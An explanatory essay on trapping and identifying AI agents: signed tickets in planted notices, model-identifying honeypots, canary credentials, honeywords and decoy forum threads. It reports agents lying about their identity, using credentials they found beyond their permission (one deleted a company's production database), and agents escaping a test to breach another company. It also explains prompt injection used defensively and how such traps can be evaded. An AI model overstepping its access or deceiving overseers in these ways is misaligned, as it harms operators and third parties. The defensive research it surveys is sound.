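The address contains a ticket, a code that the server makes for one visitor. The server signs the ticket by adding a second code, which it calculates from the first with a secret key. A visitor without the key can't invent a valid ticket, so when a valid ticket comes back, the owner knows which visitor received it. Project Honey Pot's unique email addresses work much the same way, but its owners have to wait for spam, while a ticket may come back within seconds.

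Drosera puts the notice in several places because agents read pages in different ways. For programs that download the page, it uses an invisible block and a comment in the source code. For agents that view the page in a browser, it adds a visible line at the bottom that points to llms.txt, a file that some websites provide for language models. Both llms.txt and robots.txt also contain tickets.

The software scores each visitor separately for automation, control by a language model, and hostility. In its demonstration, an ordinary crawler scores 92.7 for automation and zero for control by a model. A program that scans for security holes scores 94.5 for automation, zero for control by a model, and 82.9 for hostility. An agent that follows the notice scores 100 for both automation and control by a model. The speed and regularity of a visitor's requests never raise the score for control by a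 model.

This separation avoids the common mistake of treating strong evidence of automation as evidence of a language model. But Drosera makes one doubtful exception by also accepting a user-agent header that identifies the visitor as an AI agent, although any program can copy such a header.

### Whether a returned ticket is proof

Drosera calls a returned ticket "a proof, not a heuristic", on the grounds that a crawler can't interpret instructions and so can't follow them. Trent (2026), in *Let's Build Together*, is a little more cautious and calls it "closer to a proof".

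A crawler can't understand the notice, but it may still fetch the web address that contains the ticket. The address appears in full on the page, and some crawlers fetch anything that resembles an address. Search Engine Journal reports that John Mueller of Google has said the company's crawler may try addresses it finds in JavaScript or in a text file. In Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Discover URLs In Form Action Attributes & Text Files* (2021), he describes Google recognising something as an address and checking "to see if it works". The Internet Archive's crawler has a component that searches a file's raw bytes for anything that looks like a link.

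A particular crawler might not pick up this address, since the notice gives only the part after the domain name. But a proof has to exclude the possibility that it would, and the signature can't do that because it shows only that the visitor got the ticket from the site, not that the visitor understood the sentence around it. A curious person could also open llms.txt from the visible line and paste the address into a browser.

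The requested statement of purpose is much better evidence than a fetched ticket. A program that collects addresses would fetch the ticket but send no statement. If the visitor to the recipe site also sends a header saying that it is comparing egg-free pancake recipes for a family breakfast, something has understood both the request and its own task. An operator who knew about the notice could write a script that always sends the same sentence, so the owner should check whether the answer suits the visit. Drosera records the ticket and the statement as separate signals, but the ticket alone is enough for it to class a visitor as "confirmed", its highest level of confidence.

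Two changes would make the ticket more informative. The owner could put a second ticketed address in the same paragraph and ask visitors not to fetch it. A program that fetches every address would request both, while a model that followed the notice would request only the first. The owner could instead leave the address incomplete and ask the visitor to finish it with the answer to an easy question, as Palisade's honeypot did with questions about everyday facts. A program could then not copy the full address from the page.

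Even with these changes, the notice would detect only agents that act on it. Trent acknowledges that an agent that reads the page and touches nothing looks exactly like a careful scraper. He also says he set the weight of each signal by reasoning, because he has no real agent traffic to fit the weights to. The automation score has a known error, since a person who has turned off JavaScript looks automated. By default the software only logs such visitors.

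Compliance also doesn't show whether an agent is authorised. An agent that registers has followed the site's instructions, while one that ignores the notice and takes every recipe gets a lower score for being controlled by a model.

### Identifying the model and its software

For *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built honeypots that give an agent a reason to answer, which a hidden notice does not. The agent must provide the requested information to get something it is trying to obtain. The paper's title comes from a biblical story in which people revealed where they came from by how they pronounced a word.

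The study tries to identify both the model and its harness, the software that runs the model's commands and passes the results back to it. Investigators of one recent attack could identify both only because the attacker had accidentally left logs and configuration files exposed. A defender normally sees only incoming requests.

One of the honeypots poses as a server holding passwords and keys for electricity substations. To open a session, an agent must name the model it uses. The server rejects placeholders and the names of retired models, and repeats the request. The agent must then write several short documents, such as a log entry and a risk assessment, before it receives the keys.

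Agents often give a false name first. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 offered the names of six older models before its own. The researchers therefore take the first name that isn't on a list of common false answers, which was correct in 89% of runs. If an agent gives no usable name, they compare short sequences of letters in its writing with samples from known models.

The table shows how often each method picked the right model out of 15. For the writing, the researchers tested agents on a harness left out of the samples.

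| Honeypot | Declared name | Writing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with substation keys | 88% | 41% | 90% |
| Office that approves technical changes | 90% | 51% | 92% |
| SSH server | 84% | not used | not used |

Guessing would be right about 7% of the time, so the writing carries real information, but the declared names do most of the work.

A fourth honeypot identifies the harness without prompting the agent. Some harnesses hide part of a password before the model sees it, so the agent later tries to log in with the shortened version. The honeypot also delays one reply for 150 seconds to measure when the harness times out. Rules based on such signs correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs.

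Declared names are unreliable when models lie. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the accuracy of identification by name fell from 95% to 8%. The combined method also fell to 8%, because it accepts any valid name. Identification by writing alone barely changed, from 81% to 77%. Pasquini and colleagues suggest accepting a name only if they have writing samples for that model, which raised the combined method's accuracy to 79%. But all three false names in the test belonged to models for which they had no samples. An agent that claimed to be a different model from their collection would still fool the method.

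The percentages also apply only when the visitor is one of the 15 models. The study tested no people or ordinary scripts, so the results don't show how often the honeypots would mistake either for an agent. The researchers had also refined the honeypots using some of the same models, so the results may be better than they would be with new models. A small deployment on the internet has recorded real attacks, including one by an agent that the system identified as DeepSeek-V4.1. The researchers had not tested that model, so the system probably relied on the agent's own claim about which model it was.

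The same study shows that planted commands have become much less effective since Palisade's experiment. The researchers gave five recent models text in the "important message" style that GPT-4o had always obeyed. This text told them to report which model they were. Across 30 runs, the agents sent 27 messages to the address it specified, but none named its own model. All the agents recognised the text as a prompt injection. In 12 of the 21 runs where nothing else had revealed the honeypot, the agent concluded from the text that the server was a trap. When the service simply required a model name, agents gave the true one in 14 of 15 runs, and none treated the question as hostile during the attack.

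The 27 messages would still have been useful for detecting agents, although hacking agents try many addresses and may have sent some messages routinely.

Palisade's time limit is also outdated. In one recorded session, the model Kimi K3 took between three and nine seconds over each document, so the old test would have classified it as human. Yet it wrote one of those documents, a notice of about 60 words, in about six seconds, faster than any person could type it. A better test would compare the time with the length of the answer.

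The recipe site's owner would find this approach hard to copy, because her pages are already public and an agent needs nothing else from her. She could offer a machine-readable file of recipes to visitors that first say what they want, but a scraper that needed only the ordinary pages would never request it.

### Whether defenders are attacking other people's agents

Prompt injection is usually a technique of attackers, who might hide text on a web page to make someone's AI assistant leak private data. A defender who hides text to make an assistant do something its user never asked for exploits the same weakness, and the user may be innocent.

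Trent takes this objection seriously. An agent in a honeypot is someone else's software, he writes, and hijacking it would be "the same act with better branding". His answer is to allow only requests that leave the agent under its user's control. Drosera checks every notice, including those that website owners write themselves, and rejects text that tries to:

- override the agent's instructions;
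- extract those instructions or any passwords;
- make the agent run code;
- send it to another site;
- have it hide something from its operator.

Palisade's planted text would fail this check because it was meant to change the agent's goal and then get the agent to reveal its original instructions. But the targets had broken into a server, so their operators have a much weaker claim to be left alone.

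The distinction is reasonable, but the notice is still a form of prompt injection, because it is meant to make a model do something its user didn't request. Pasquini and colleagues describe the boundary between injection and their own required fields as "fuzzy and hard to trace". They argue that their honeypots contain no instruction addressed to the model and only change the agent's task slightly. It is more useful to ask how much the text burdens the agent's user than whether it counts as an injection. A request to fetch one more page is almost no burden. Site owners already make requests of automated visitors in robots.txt, and an agent is free to refuse.

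The location of the text matters as well. Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, reports that the security company Tracebit placed text next to passwords and keys in cloud accounts, which stopped AI agents that were attacking the accounts. The text asks for something that the model's safety training forbids, so the model refuses and abandons the attack. This is far more intrusive than a request to register, but a visitor who reaches those passwords and keys has probably broken in. On the recipe page, the same text would stop an assistant whose user only wanted a pancake recipe. Schneier adds that the method works only on models with such safeguards, so attackers could avoid it by using models without them.

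A harmless request can also become harmful because of what happens after the agent complies. In the demonstration, Drosera sends the newly registered agent into an endless maze of meaningless pages, which uses up its time and its model's context window. The agent's user may have to pay for that. The maze also penalises the agent for relying on the notice, which described registration as free. Owners can choose a simple final reply instead, and on a public site they should, because the request is honest only if registration works as the notice describes.

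Asking an assistant to state its purpose can also expose private information about its user. A person looking for low-potassium recipes may have told her assistant about a kidney disease, and an assistant that explains its task too fully would disclose this to a website she has never heard of. The site's owner could instead ask what kind of dish she wants, which tests understanding nearly as well and is much less likely to reveal why she wants it.

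## Fake credentials that report when they are used

Attackers answered the honeypot because they wanted its substation keys, but a key can also be the decoy itself. A canary credential is a password, key or login code that opens nothing of value and raises an alarm when somebody tries it. Its owner leaves it where only an intruder or a harvester should find it.

Suppose the owner of the recipe site wants to know whether anyone is stealing passwords from her server. She gets a canary key for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The security company Thinkst has offered these keys free since 2017, according to its *Introducing the AWS Infrastructure Canarytoken* (2025). She puts the key in a file called .env, where web applications often keep passwords. Her site never uses the key, and the AWS account behind it belongs to Thinkst.

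Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) describes a decoy AWS key that is valid but has no permissions. When a thief tries it, AWS refuses the request and logs the attempt, including the thief's network address, the operation and some details of the software. Thinkst finds the key in the log and alerts the owner. Thinkst warns that Amazon's logging can delay the alert by 2 to 30 minutes. A few AWS operations don't appear in the log, so a thief might use one to test a key unnoticed. Thinkst therefore also checks a report, available every four hours, that gives the time of each key's last use but not the user's network address.

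### Collection, then use

A canary key, like a spamtrap address, is collected first and used later. The website's log can show who took the .env file, and Amazon's log shows who tried the key. The key is a long random code, so nobody will guess it or enter it through a typing error, a common cause of innocent hits on spamtraps.

The software company Grafana Labs plants a different fake key, or canary, in each of its code repositories, so that a stolen canary identifies the repository it came from. In April 2025 an attacker exploited a flaw in one of the company's automated workflows, stole some credentials and ran TruffleHog, a program that checks whether stolen keys work. One of the credentials was a canary, and according to Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025), the alert revealed the exact entry point and staff contained the intrusion within minutes. The company had also had false alarms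 from a few employees who found canaries and tried them out of curiosity. It advises against putting many canaries in public repositories, where automated scanners look for leaked keys and test them.

### Honeywords

*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) proposed a similar trap for people who steal password files. Websites normally store a scrambled form of each password, but a thief with the file can recover many of the originals by scrambling likely guesses and comparing the results. In this scheme, the website stores 20 possible passwords for each user, 19 of them decoys. A separate server, the "honeychecker", stores only the position of the real one.

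Suppose a customer's real password is in position 7. When she types it, the website finds a match there and sends the position to the honeychecker, which confirms that it is correct. A thief who has recovered all 20 passwords might enter the one in position 12. The website finds a match there too, but the honeychecker raises an alarm. If the thief can't tell the passwords apart, he has a 95% chance of setting off the alarm.

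The decoys have to be plausible. In Juels and Rivest's example of a list containing "57\*flavors", "57\*flavrbn" and "57\*flavctz", anyone would choose the first. The decoys also have to be hard to enter by accident. If the passwords end in three-digit numbers that differ by multiples of 13, getting one digit wrong or swapping two neighbouring digits can't turn a customer's password into a decoy. In some versions of the scheme, someone who knows a customer's real password may be able to work out a likely decoy and enter it to get her account locked.

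The same arithmetic applies to keys that an AI agent finds on a server. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026), a thief who picks one credential at random has a k/(m + k) chance of picking a canary, where k is the number of canaries and m is the number of real credentials. With two real keys and six canaries, the chance is 75%. It can fall sharply if the agent has other clues, such as a program on the server that visibly uses one of the keys.

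### The theft of August and September 2026

The blogger hrbrmstr and Glenn Thorpe run a small group of honeypots that offered canary AWS credentials in fake .env files, with a new set for each theft. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, hrbrmstr (2026) reports that six machines rented from Google's cloud took 53 sets of these credentials over six days.

On 29 August a machine in Tokyo collected 17 sets of fake credentials. Ten seconds later it began sending requests to Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. It made 19 requests for Amazon's cheapest text model, and AWS refused them all. hrbrmstr suggests the thief may have been testing the credentials before selling them, trying to use a model at someone else's expense, or finding out what else the credentials gave access to.

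The two logs together show that the Tokyo machine both took the credentials and tried to use them. A machine in Brussels tried a canary on 3 September, again ten seconds after the theft, but hrbrmstr found no trace of it in the honeypots' logs, whose last entry was from 20 minutes earlier. The missing visit may explain why the total is 53 in the post's summary and 52 in its text.

Other stolen canaries were used by machines that had not stolen them. On 3 September, computers in Amazon's cloud used some of them to make 34 requests in one second, mostly to check how much email and how many text messages the account could send. hrbrmstr attributes these requests to a separate operator. As with Project Honey Pot's addresses, the unique credential links the theft to the use but doesn't show how the credential got from one machine to the other.

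Anyone who relied on the names in the honeypots' logs would have accused the wrong companies. The thieves sent between 43 and 473 different user-agent headers on each run, including those of GPTBot, ClaudeBot and xAI's GrokBot. The IP addresses belonged to Google's cloud, so a single lookup could show that the visitor was not xAI's crawler.

GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Posing as AI Crawlers* also describes scanners that used six AI crawler names while searching for credentials between 28 July and 23 August 2026. They came from 824 addresses, none of which was on the lists that the crawlers' real operators publish. Under those six names the scanners never requested robots.txt, the file that the real ClaudeBot requested most often. All 263,849 sessions that used the name Google-Extended were forged, because no Google crawler identifies itself that way. Website owners write that name in robots.txt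 to refuse AI training.

The September canaries gave much clearer evidence that visitors lacked permission than a forbidden web page does, since nobody had authorised them to use someone else's AWS credentials. The speed of the requests and the hundreds of false names also show that the requests were automated, but not that a language model controlled them. hrbrmstr describes one script working through a fixed list of file names, which doesn't require a language model.

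A model could still have helped to write the script or sort the stolen files. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes an operation called Bissa scanner, which used Anthropic's coding agent and stored more than 30,000 .env files with different names in 12 days of April 2026. Its requests to a website might have looked like those of an ordinary scanner.

### Four experiments with agents and decoys

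An experimenter has to control the agents to find out what they do with planted credentials. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) built a mock service that would export a set of records to anyone with the right key, and deliberately included a debugging page that leaked the key. The attackers were agents that used small language models running on the researcher's own computer.

The opening study used a model with 9.7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Ghifiardi placed decoys elsewhere on the service, including a backup file with a canary key and an internal address listed in robots.txt. He ran one session without decoys and one with each of two versions of the decoys. In both sessions with decoys, the agent read the real key on the debugging page and exported the records within six requests, without touching a decoy. Without decoys, the agent found the key but ran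 out of time because it kept trying the wrong export address. Three sessions can't establish a rate, but they show that an agent may not touch a decoy when it has an easier route.

Ghifiardi then put the canary in the place of the leak. A model with 4 billion parameters attacked three versions of the service, 20 times each:

| Debugging page | Agent exported the records | Service cut the agent off |
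|---|---|---|
| Leaked the real key | 20 of 20 sessions | 0 of 20 |
| Closed, with no decoy | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Supplied a canary key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

In the remaining session with a canary, the agent read the page but tried a different, invalid key. The 19 hits don't show how often an agent would find such a page unaided, because the task instructions specified where to look.

Closing the leak protected the records equally well with or without the canary. Ghifiardi concludes that the canary's measurable benefit was identifying the attacker and cutting it off. That is right for this experiment, but no agent succeeded once the leak was closed, so the experiment could not have shown any extra protection from the canary. A service with flaws that its owner hasn't found might benefit more from one.

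There is some evidence that it would. The security company Tracebit tested ten leading models in a real AWS environment. Its *Context Bomb Canaries and AI Posture* reports that merely telling agents there might be decoys reduced the share that took over the whole system from 20% to 3%. Of the agents that gained administrator access, 95.9% had touched a canary before doing anything critical, so larger models don't necessarily avoid decoys the way Ghifiardi's did. However, Tracebit sells canaries, so it has a commercial interest in these results. *Deception and the OpenAI / Hugging Face agentic breach* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also recommended canaries to slow attackers down, after agents escaped from one of OpenAI's tests and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

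### Cutting off one client

Ghifiardi's next study tested what happens after an alarm. A script ran a legitimate client and an attacker with a valid key to a service. The attacker then logged in to OpenCanary, a program that imitates a server and reports anyone who tries to use it. The service blocked the attacker's next export within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login, even though the key was still valid. An earlier run took 266 milliseconds. The legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. Two scripted runs don't show how the system would cope with heavy traffic.

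The last study put groups of attacking agents on the service alongside one legitimate client. In one run, three of the five attackers used the canary, and the service cut them off 39 to 59 seconds after giving it to them. It refused their 58 later requests while the other agents kept their access. Nobody exported any records, but the canary was only partly responsible, because all 90 export requests went to an address that didn't exist.

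In another run the legitimate client was also an agent. Its instructions contained the correct key, but it opened the debugging page, used the key it found there instead and lost its access. In the run with the three captured attackers, the legitimate agent saw the same bait but did not use it.

Other experiments suggest that this result wasn't a one-off. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small models ordinary tasks on databases that also contained an administrator's credential. Agents with restricted accounts read the credential in 106 trials and used it in 24 of them, mostly after the database had refused an operation. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested three recent coding models in simulated sessions where the agent's own login failed and a colleague's was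 in a nearby file. Each model used the colleague's login in between 1 and 6 of its 100 sessions. In some sessions the agent never came across that login, so the rate among agents that saw it must be higher.

In April 2026, a coding agent working for the software company PocketOS had trouble with its credentials and found another token in an unrelated file. It used the token to delete the company's production database in nine seconds, according to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*. If the token had been a canary, the alarm would have been justified, but the company's own agent would have set it off, not an intruder.

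### Issuing keys to agents

Platforms that give agents API keys (which identify a program to a service) or session tokens (temporary codes that keep a visitor logged in) should issue each agent its own, separate from its user's. If a person and three agents share a key, the platform can't tell from a canary hit which of them was responsible, and revoking the key stops all four. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) lists this lack of attribution among the common failures behind recent incidents. It also cites a survey of 5,205 programs that connect agents to outside tools, which found that 53% of the programs relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens.

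Cancelling only the canary does not stop an attacker, who may also hold a real key. The platform needs to suspend the client that used it, but only briefly, because the client may be a legitimate agent that made a bad choice. Ghifiardi's service lifted its suspensions after 15 minutes. It mostly recognised clients by their network connection, so on the open internet a suspension could lock out everyone in an office that shares one address. A platform that issues a separate token to each agent can avoid this by suspending only the session that presented the canary.

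Platforms can also reduce innocent hits by giving agents fewer reasons to handle keys. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) argues for keeping real keys in a vault, outside the text the model reads. An agent that never needs to enter a key has no ordinary reason to try one it finds in a file, so its use of a canary is more suspicious.

Tracebit instructs its customers' approved coding agents to avoid canaries. This should reduce false alarms, but Tracebit has to hide the instructions from intruders, who could also use them to avoid the canaries. Some of its canaries send an alert as soon as somebody reads them, and coding agents read almost everything they can reach. An alarm triggered only by an attempt to use the credential will flag fewer approved agents, but it will miss an intruder who only copies the credential.

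## Decoy accounts and posts for catching agents that publish

A canary key rarely causes a false alarm because ordinary visitors to a website never see it. Agents that post comments are harder to trap because they read the same threads as everyone else. Suppose the recipe site has a discussion board, and its owner suspects that agents are recommending kitchen gadgets there. If she starts a decoy thread asking how to rescue a split sauce, an agent may reply, but so will several of her regular members. If she hides the thread from members, she also hides it from any agent that views the board through a browser, as members do.

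She could partly make up for a decoy being visible in other ways. She could create an account with no friends and no interesting posts, so that nobody has a reason to contact it. She could write a post that people are unlikely to find or answer but that a program searching for a keyword will pick up. Or she could ignore single replies and look for accounts that contact several unrelated decoys. A member may well answer one decoy, but few would answer three in a week about sauces, oven repairs and knife sharpening.

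### Profiles that nobody should befriend

Researchers tried decoy profiles on MySpace in 2007, when it was the largest social network. *Uncovering Social Spammers* (Lee, Caverlee and Webb, 2010) describes 51 decoys from the research behind *Social Honeypots*, one for each US state and one for Washington, D.C. In four months, the decoys received unsolicited friend requests from 1,570 profiles. Many of those profiles advertised pornography or pills, and 57.2% had copied their "About Me" text from another profile.

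Stringhini, Kruegel and Vigna (2010), in *Detecting Spammers on Social Networks*, ran a much larger test, with 300 decoy profiles on each of three networks for about a year. The researchers gave the profiles ordinary names by combining the first names and surnames of real users. The profiles sent no friend requests but accepted every one they received. The researchers then examined the accounts that had made contact, at first by hand, to decide which were spammers.

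| Network | Accounts that made contact | Spammers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 3,831 | 173 | 5% |
| MySpace | 22 | 8 | 36% |
| Twitter | 397 | 361 | 91% |

The same design therefore worked well on Twitter and badly on Facebook. Some real Facebook users sent requests to the decoys because they were trying to collect as many friends as possible, and others because they wanted to meet people in their area. A few decoys happened to share a name with a real person, whose friends got in touch. Accepting requests made the problem worse, because Facebook then suggested the decoy to the real user's friends, and some of them sent requests too.

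In the third study, *Seven Months with the Devils*, Lee, Eoff and Caverlee (2011) ran 60 decoys on Twitter that posted random messages, and collected about 36,000 suspects. They reasoned that a legitimate user would have no reason to follow such an account. Twitter suspended 5,562 of the 23,869 accounts they examined, on average 18 days after contact with a decoy. The researchers sorted the accounts into groups, inspected the main groups, and concluded that most of the accounts Twitter hadn't suspended also belonged to spammers or aggressive promoters. They may be right, but they didn't confirm this account by account, and the Facebook results are a reason for caution. Repeated contact is more convincing evidence. In this study, 5,773 accounts followed more than one decoy, and one followed 27.

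All three teams also used the decoys to train software that could find spammers who had never contacted a decoy. Stringhini and colleagues trained theirs on 500 spam profiles, some from the decoys and some they had picked from Twitter's public feed. Its criteria included how many messages contained links and how similar the messages were. In three months it flagged 15,932 accounts. Twitter judged 75 to be mistakes and deleted the other 15,857, over forty times as many as had contacted the decoys.

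### Posts that a keyword search finds

A public post can attract mostly programs. For *Conning the Crypto Conman* (2024), researchers opened a Twitter account with no followers and posted two sentences of random words, including "help" and "Metamask", the name of a cryptocurrency wallet. They got 23 replies from scammers in about four minutes. Hardly anyone could have found the post that quickly without searching for those words, and a human reader would have seen that it made no sense. Without the word "help", the post attracted less attention.

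In *TBTrackerX*, Akhtar, Masood and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea on a larger scale. In March 2024, their single decoy account on X (formerly Twitter) posted every 12 hours. Each post combined a short plea such as "I need help with", one of ten keywords, and a time code that kept the posts from being identical. The account received 4,452 replies from 2,647 accounts. Words like "metamask" and "hacked" attracted fake support staff, while "cashapp" and "sugar daddy" attracted people or programs promising gifts of money. By December, X had suspended between 57% and 67% of the accounts in each of the study's three malicious groups.

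The researchers also chose the keywords "logo", "graphic designer" and "essay", which they expected to attract honest business. Posts with these keywords drew replies from 247 accounts, many offering freelance work. A freelancer may use a program to find customers without wanting to cheat anyone, so a reply to a keyword decoy is better evidence of automated searching than of bad intent. At least one account asked what the time code in the post meant, which suggests that a person or a fairly capable program was reading the replies.

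Three reviewers later examined the accounts that were still active and classified 96% as bots and 4% as people. Akhtar and colleagues take this as a sign of very few false positives. But the reviewers had no independent record of who ran each account. They judged by repetitive wording and regular timing, which a person pasting the same sales pitch all day would also show.

### What language models have changed

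Nobody seems to have published a trial of decoy accounts on social agents known to run on language models. The work on X comes closest, because some of the accounts it attracted may have used language models. Akhtar and colleagues ran the replies through two OpenAI detectors for AI-written text. The detectors flagged between 71% and 84% of the accounts in three of the four groups. In the fourth, where most replies were as short as "DM me", they flagged about a fifth.

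This is weak evidence because almost all such detectors do badly on short texts, as *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) notes. About half of the replies from fake support staff also had a contact address in brackets, as if a program had filled in a template. Older software that swaps words for synonyms could have produced many of these replies.

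If language models did write the replies, the random-word post would be a poor decoy for the next generation of agents. A script that matches keywords will reply to nonsense that contains them, but a model can recognise the nonsense and not reply. A decoy that attracts models has to make sense, so it will also attract people.

Hits have also become harder to check. In 2010 a researcher could look at an account and see the same advertisement forty times. On X, the replies within each campaign had nearly the same meaning but few words in common, so a search for duplicates would have missed most of them. Trokhymovych and colleagues trained detectors on AI-written posts that imitated particular users of Reddit and Telegram. They measured how often a detector gives a random AI-written post a higher score than a random human one; guessing would give 50%. Their best detector reached 97% on their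 own data, but none exceeded about 72% on posts from real Twitter bots.

People do no better at identifying bots. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier studies, at least half of the accounts people identified as bots were typically genuine. Its own data came from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network, where 80 bots had learned to spread opinions without getting suspended. Combining participants' reports with automated detectors worked better than either alone. A similar network would suit the missing trial because researchers could add decoy threads and would know which accounts were agents.

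### How many decoys an agent will meet

A decoy thread can catch an agent only if the agent replies to it. Suppose the recipe site's board has 10,000 threads, and 50 of them are decoys. The share of decoys, d, is then 0.5%. If an agent picks a thread at random, it misses the decoys with probability 1 − d, or 99.5%. If it picks n threads in this way, it misses them every time with probability (1 − d)^n, so the chance of at least one hit is

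1 − (1 − d)^n.

For an agent that replies to 200 threads, this chance is about 63%. It would have to reply to about 460 threads for the chance to reach 90%.

The owner can't act on a single reply to a decoy, because her members also reply to decoys. The table compares the agent with a member who replies to 20 threads, where both choose threads at random.

| | At least one decoy | At least two decoys |
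|---|---|---|
| Agent, 200 replies | 63% | 26% |
| Member, 20 replies | 10% | 0.4% |

Waiting for a second hit protects nearly all such members, but it also misses almost three-quarters of the agents. It doesn't protect a member who writes 200 replies herself, because the calculation uses only the number of replies and so treats her the same as the agent. Whether even 0.4% is acceptable depends on the ratio of members to agents.

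The formula also assumes that the agent picks threads at random, which an agent with something to sell doesn't do. Suppose it replies only to the 2,000 threads that mention kitchen gadgets. If 40 of the 50 decoys mention gadgets, decoys make up 2% of those threads, and 200 replies give about a 98% chance of hitting at least one. If all 50 decoys are about sauces, the chance is zero, however many replies the agent writes. The agent might also favour busy threads or posters with a long history, and a new decoy account would have neither.

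Spammers were already choosing their targets when bots were simple. Stringhini and colleagues found that many Facebook bots picked people by first name, apparently from lists of male names. Yang, Zhang and Gu, in *A Taste of Tweets*, gave their Twitter decoys a range of habits to learn which ones spammers preferred. Zhu (2014) found that a certain type of existing Twitter account attracted spammers 8,000 times more efficiently than researchers' handmade decoys. But such accounts, like live email traps, also receive messages that their owners want.

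The owner can therefore catch more of the agents she knows about by copying the threads where she has already seen suspicious replies than by spreading decoys evenly, but she will learn very little about any others.

### The University of Zurich's accounts on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there, without telling the forum, to test whether language models could persuade people. Some were written as if by a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the original poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their Reddit history, so that the argument could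 suit them.

No user or moderator exposed the experiment. The researchers told the moderators about it in March 2025, after they had finished collecting data, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The forum's rules forbid bots and undisclosed AI-written text. The moderators published the names of 13 accounts and said that Reddit had already removed others, so Reddit's systems had detected part of the operation without identifying what it was. In a draft paper, the researchers wrote that users had never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. After protests over the experiment, they decided not to publish the results.

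The operation's accounts would probably have commented on decoy threads without being exposed. If 0.5% of the threads had been decoys and the accounts had chosen threads at random, eight or nine of their 1,700 comments would have landed on decoys. But the forum exists for strangers to reply to one another, so hundreds of honest users would have answered the same decoys. Looking for accounts that hit more than one decoy would not have helped much either. Even if the 13 named accounts had written every comment, they would have averaged only about 130 each, giving any one account about a 14% chance of hitting at least two decoys, the same as a human who commented as often.

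The researchers' use of personal histories is a better basis for a decoy. The moderators could have posted similar opinions from several invented people, with past comments suggesting a retired farmer in one case and a left-wing student in another. An account that changed its arguments to suit each history would have exposed itself. But people also look at a poster's history before replying, and the moderators would have needed many replies from one account to see the pattern. On the figures above, the average account would have replied to fewer than one decoy. The moderators could have combined evidence from several accounts only if they already suspected that the accounts were connected.

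Odd-looking decoys would not have worked either, because the researchers said they had read every comment before posting it. That review also makes it harder to call the accounts AI agents, since people approved what the model wrote.

### Two emails and a sign-up form

Agents can also contact people directly. Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2 September 2026) includes two emails whose senders said they were autonomous AI agents. One sender, signing as Tenner, said it was a copy of Claude with a server, $4.75 in cryptocurrency and 24 hours to turn the money into $10.

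The emails came to a real address, and many people write to Schneier about security, so their arrival doesn't show whether the address was harvested or whether the senders had permission. The evidence that agents wrote them is also weak. When a reader suggested that a person might be pretending to be an AI, Schneier replied "Possibly" and added that both emails read like AI writing. A person may also have set up the agent and told it to seek publicity.

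Schneier supposes that agents write to him because the models' training data presents him as someone to contact about such things. If so, an agent with a security finding will look for a well-known expert, and a decoy expert with no reputation will get no messages for a long time. The recipe site's owner would do better with a decoy that suits her subject, such as the contact address of an invented food blogger who reviews gadgets, though it would also receive mail from human publicists.

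Tenner also listed what stopped it from posting. Four servers on the social network Mastodon required it to solve CAPTCHAs. Another forum deleted its post because the account was less than seven days old. It could not sign up for Reddit because the form needed a full browser, which its server had too little memory to run. Ordinary controls like these may turn away weaker agents before they reach a decoy thread, so the threads will mostly test agents that are good at getting past them.

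The sender of the other email said it had surveyed the sign-up forms of sites that use Lemmy, software for independently run discussion sites. Of the 477 sites that responded, 257 required a written application, and eight of those forms contained an instruction aimed at bots. The form on lemmy.ml, the largest of these sites, has an instruction for bots to ignore the rest of the form and enter the answer to 24+24. Another form contains 59 invisible characters that decode to an instruction to list "safety" as an interest.

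Unlike a decoy thread, the invisible instruction helps distinguish AI agents from people and simple scripts. A person who reads the form on screen won't see it and would mention safety only by chance, and a simple script wouldn't understand it. Someone who pasted the form into a chatbot and copied the answer might also be caught, but the visible part of the form says that the site will reject AI-generated applications. The recipe site's owner could add a similar instruction to her own form without inventing a person or wasting a member's time. However, it would catch an agent only if the agent signed up itself, not if a person had opened the account for it.

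### Who is posting on a network made for agents

A hit on a decoy thread would be easier to interpret if agents and people posted in recognisably different ways. Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only, is a useful test. If researchers can't separate human direction from agent activity there, moderators on an ordinary forum are unlikely to manage it from a few replies.

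*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) used the timing of posts. Most agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent every four hours or more to check the site and decide whether to post, but a person can tell the agent to post at any moment. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. One with gaps of 0.2, 9, 1, 0.3 and 9.5 hours has the same average gap but scores above 1.

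Li classed agents scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. Li also traced six widely reported episodes, which included agents claiming to be conscious and founding a religion, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

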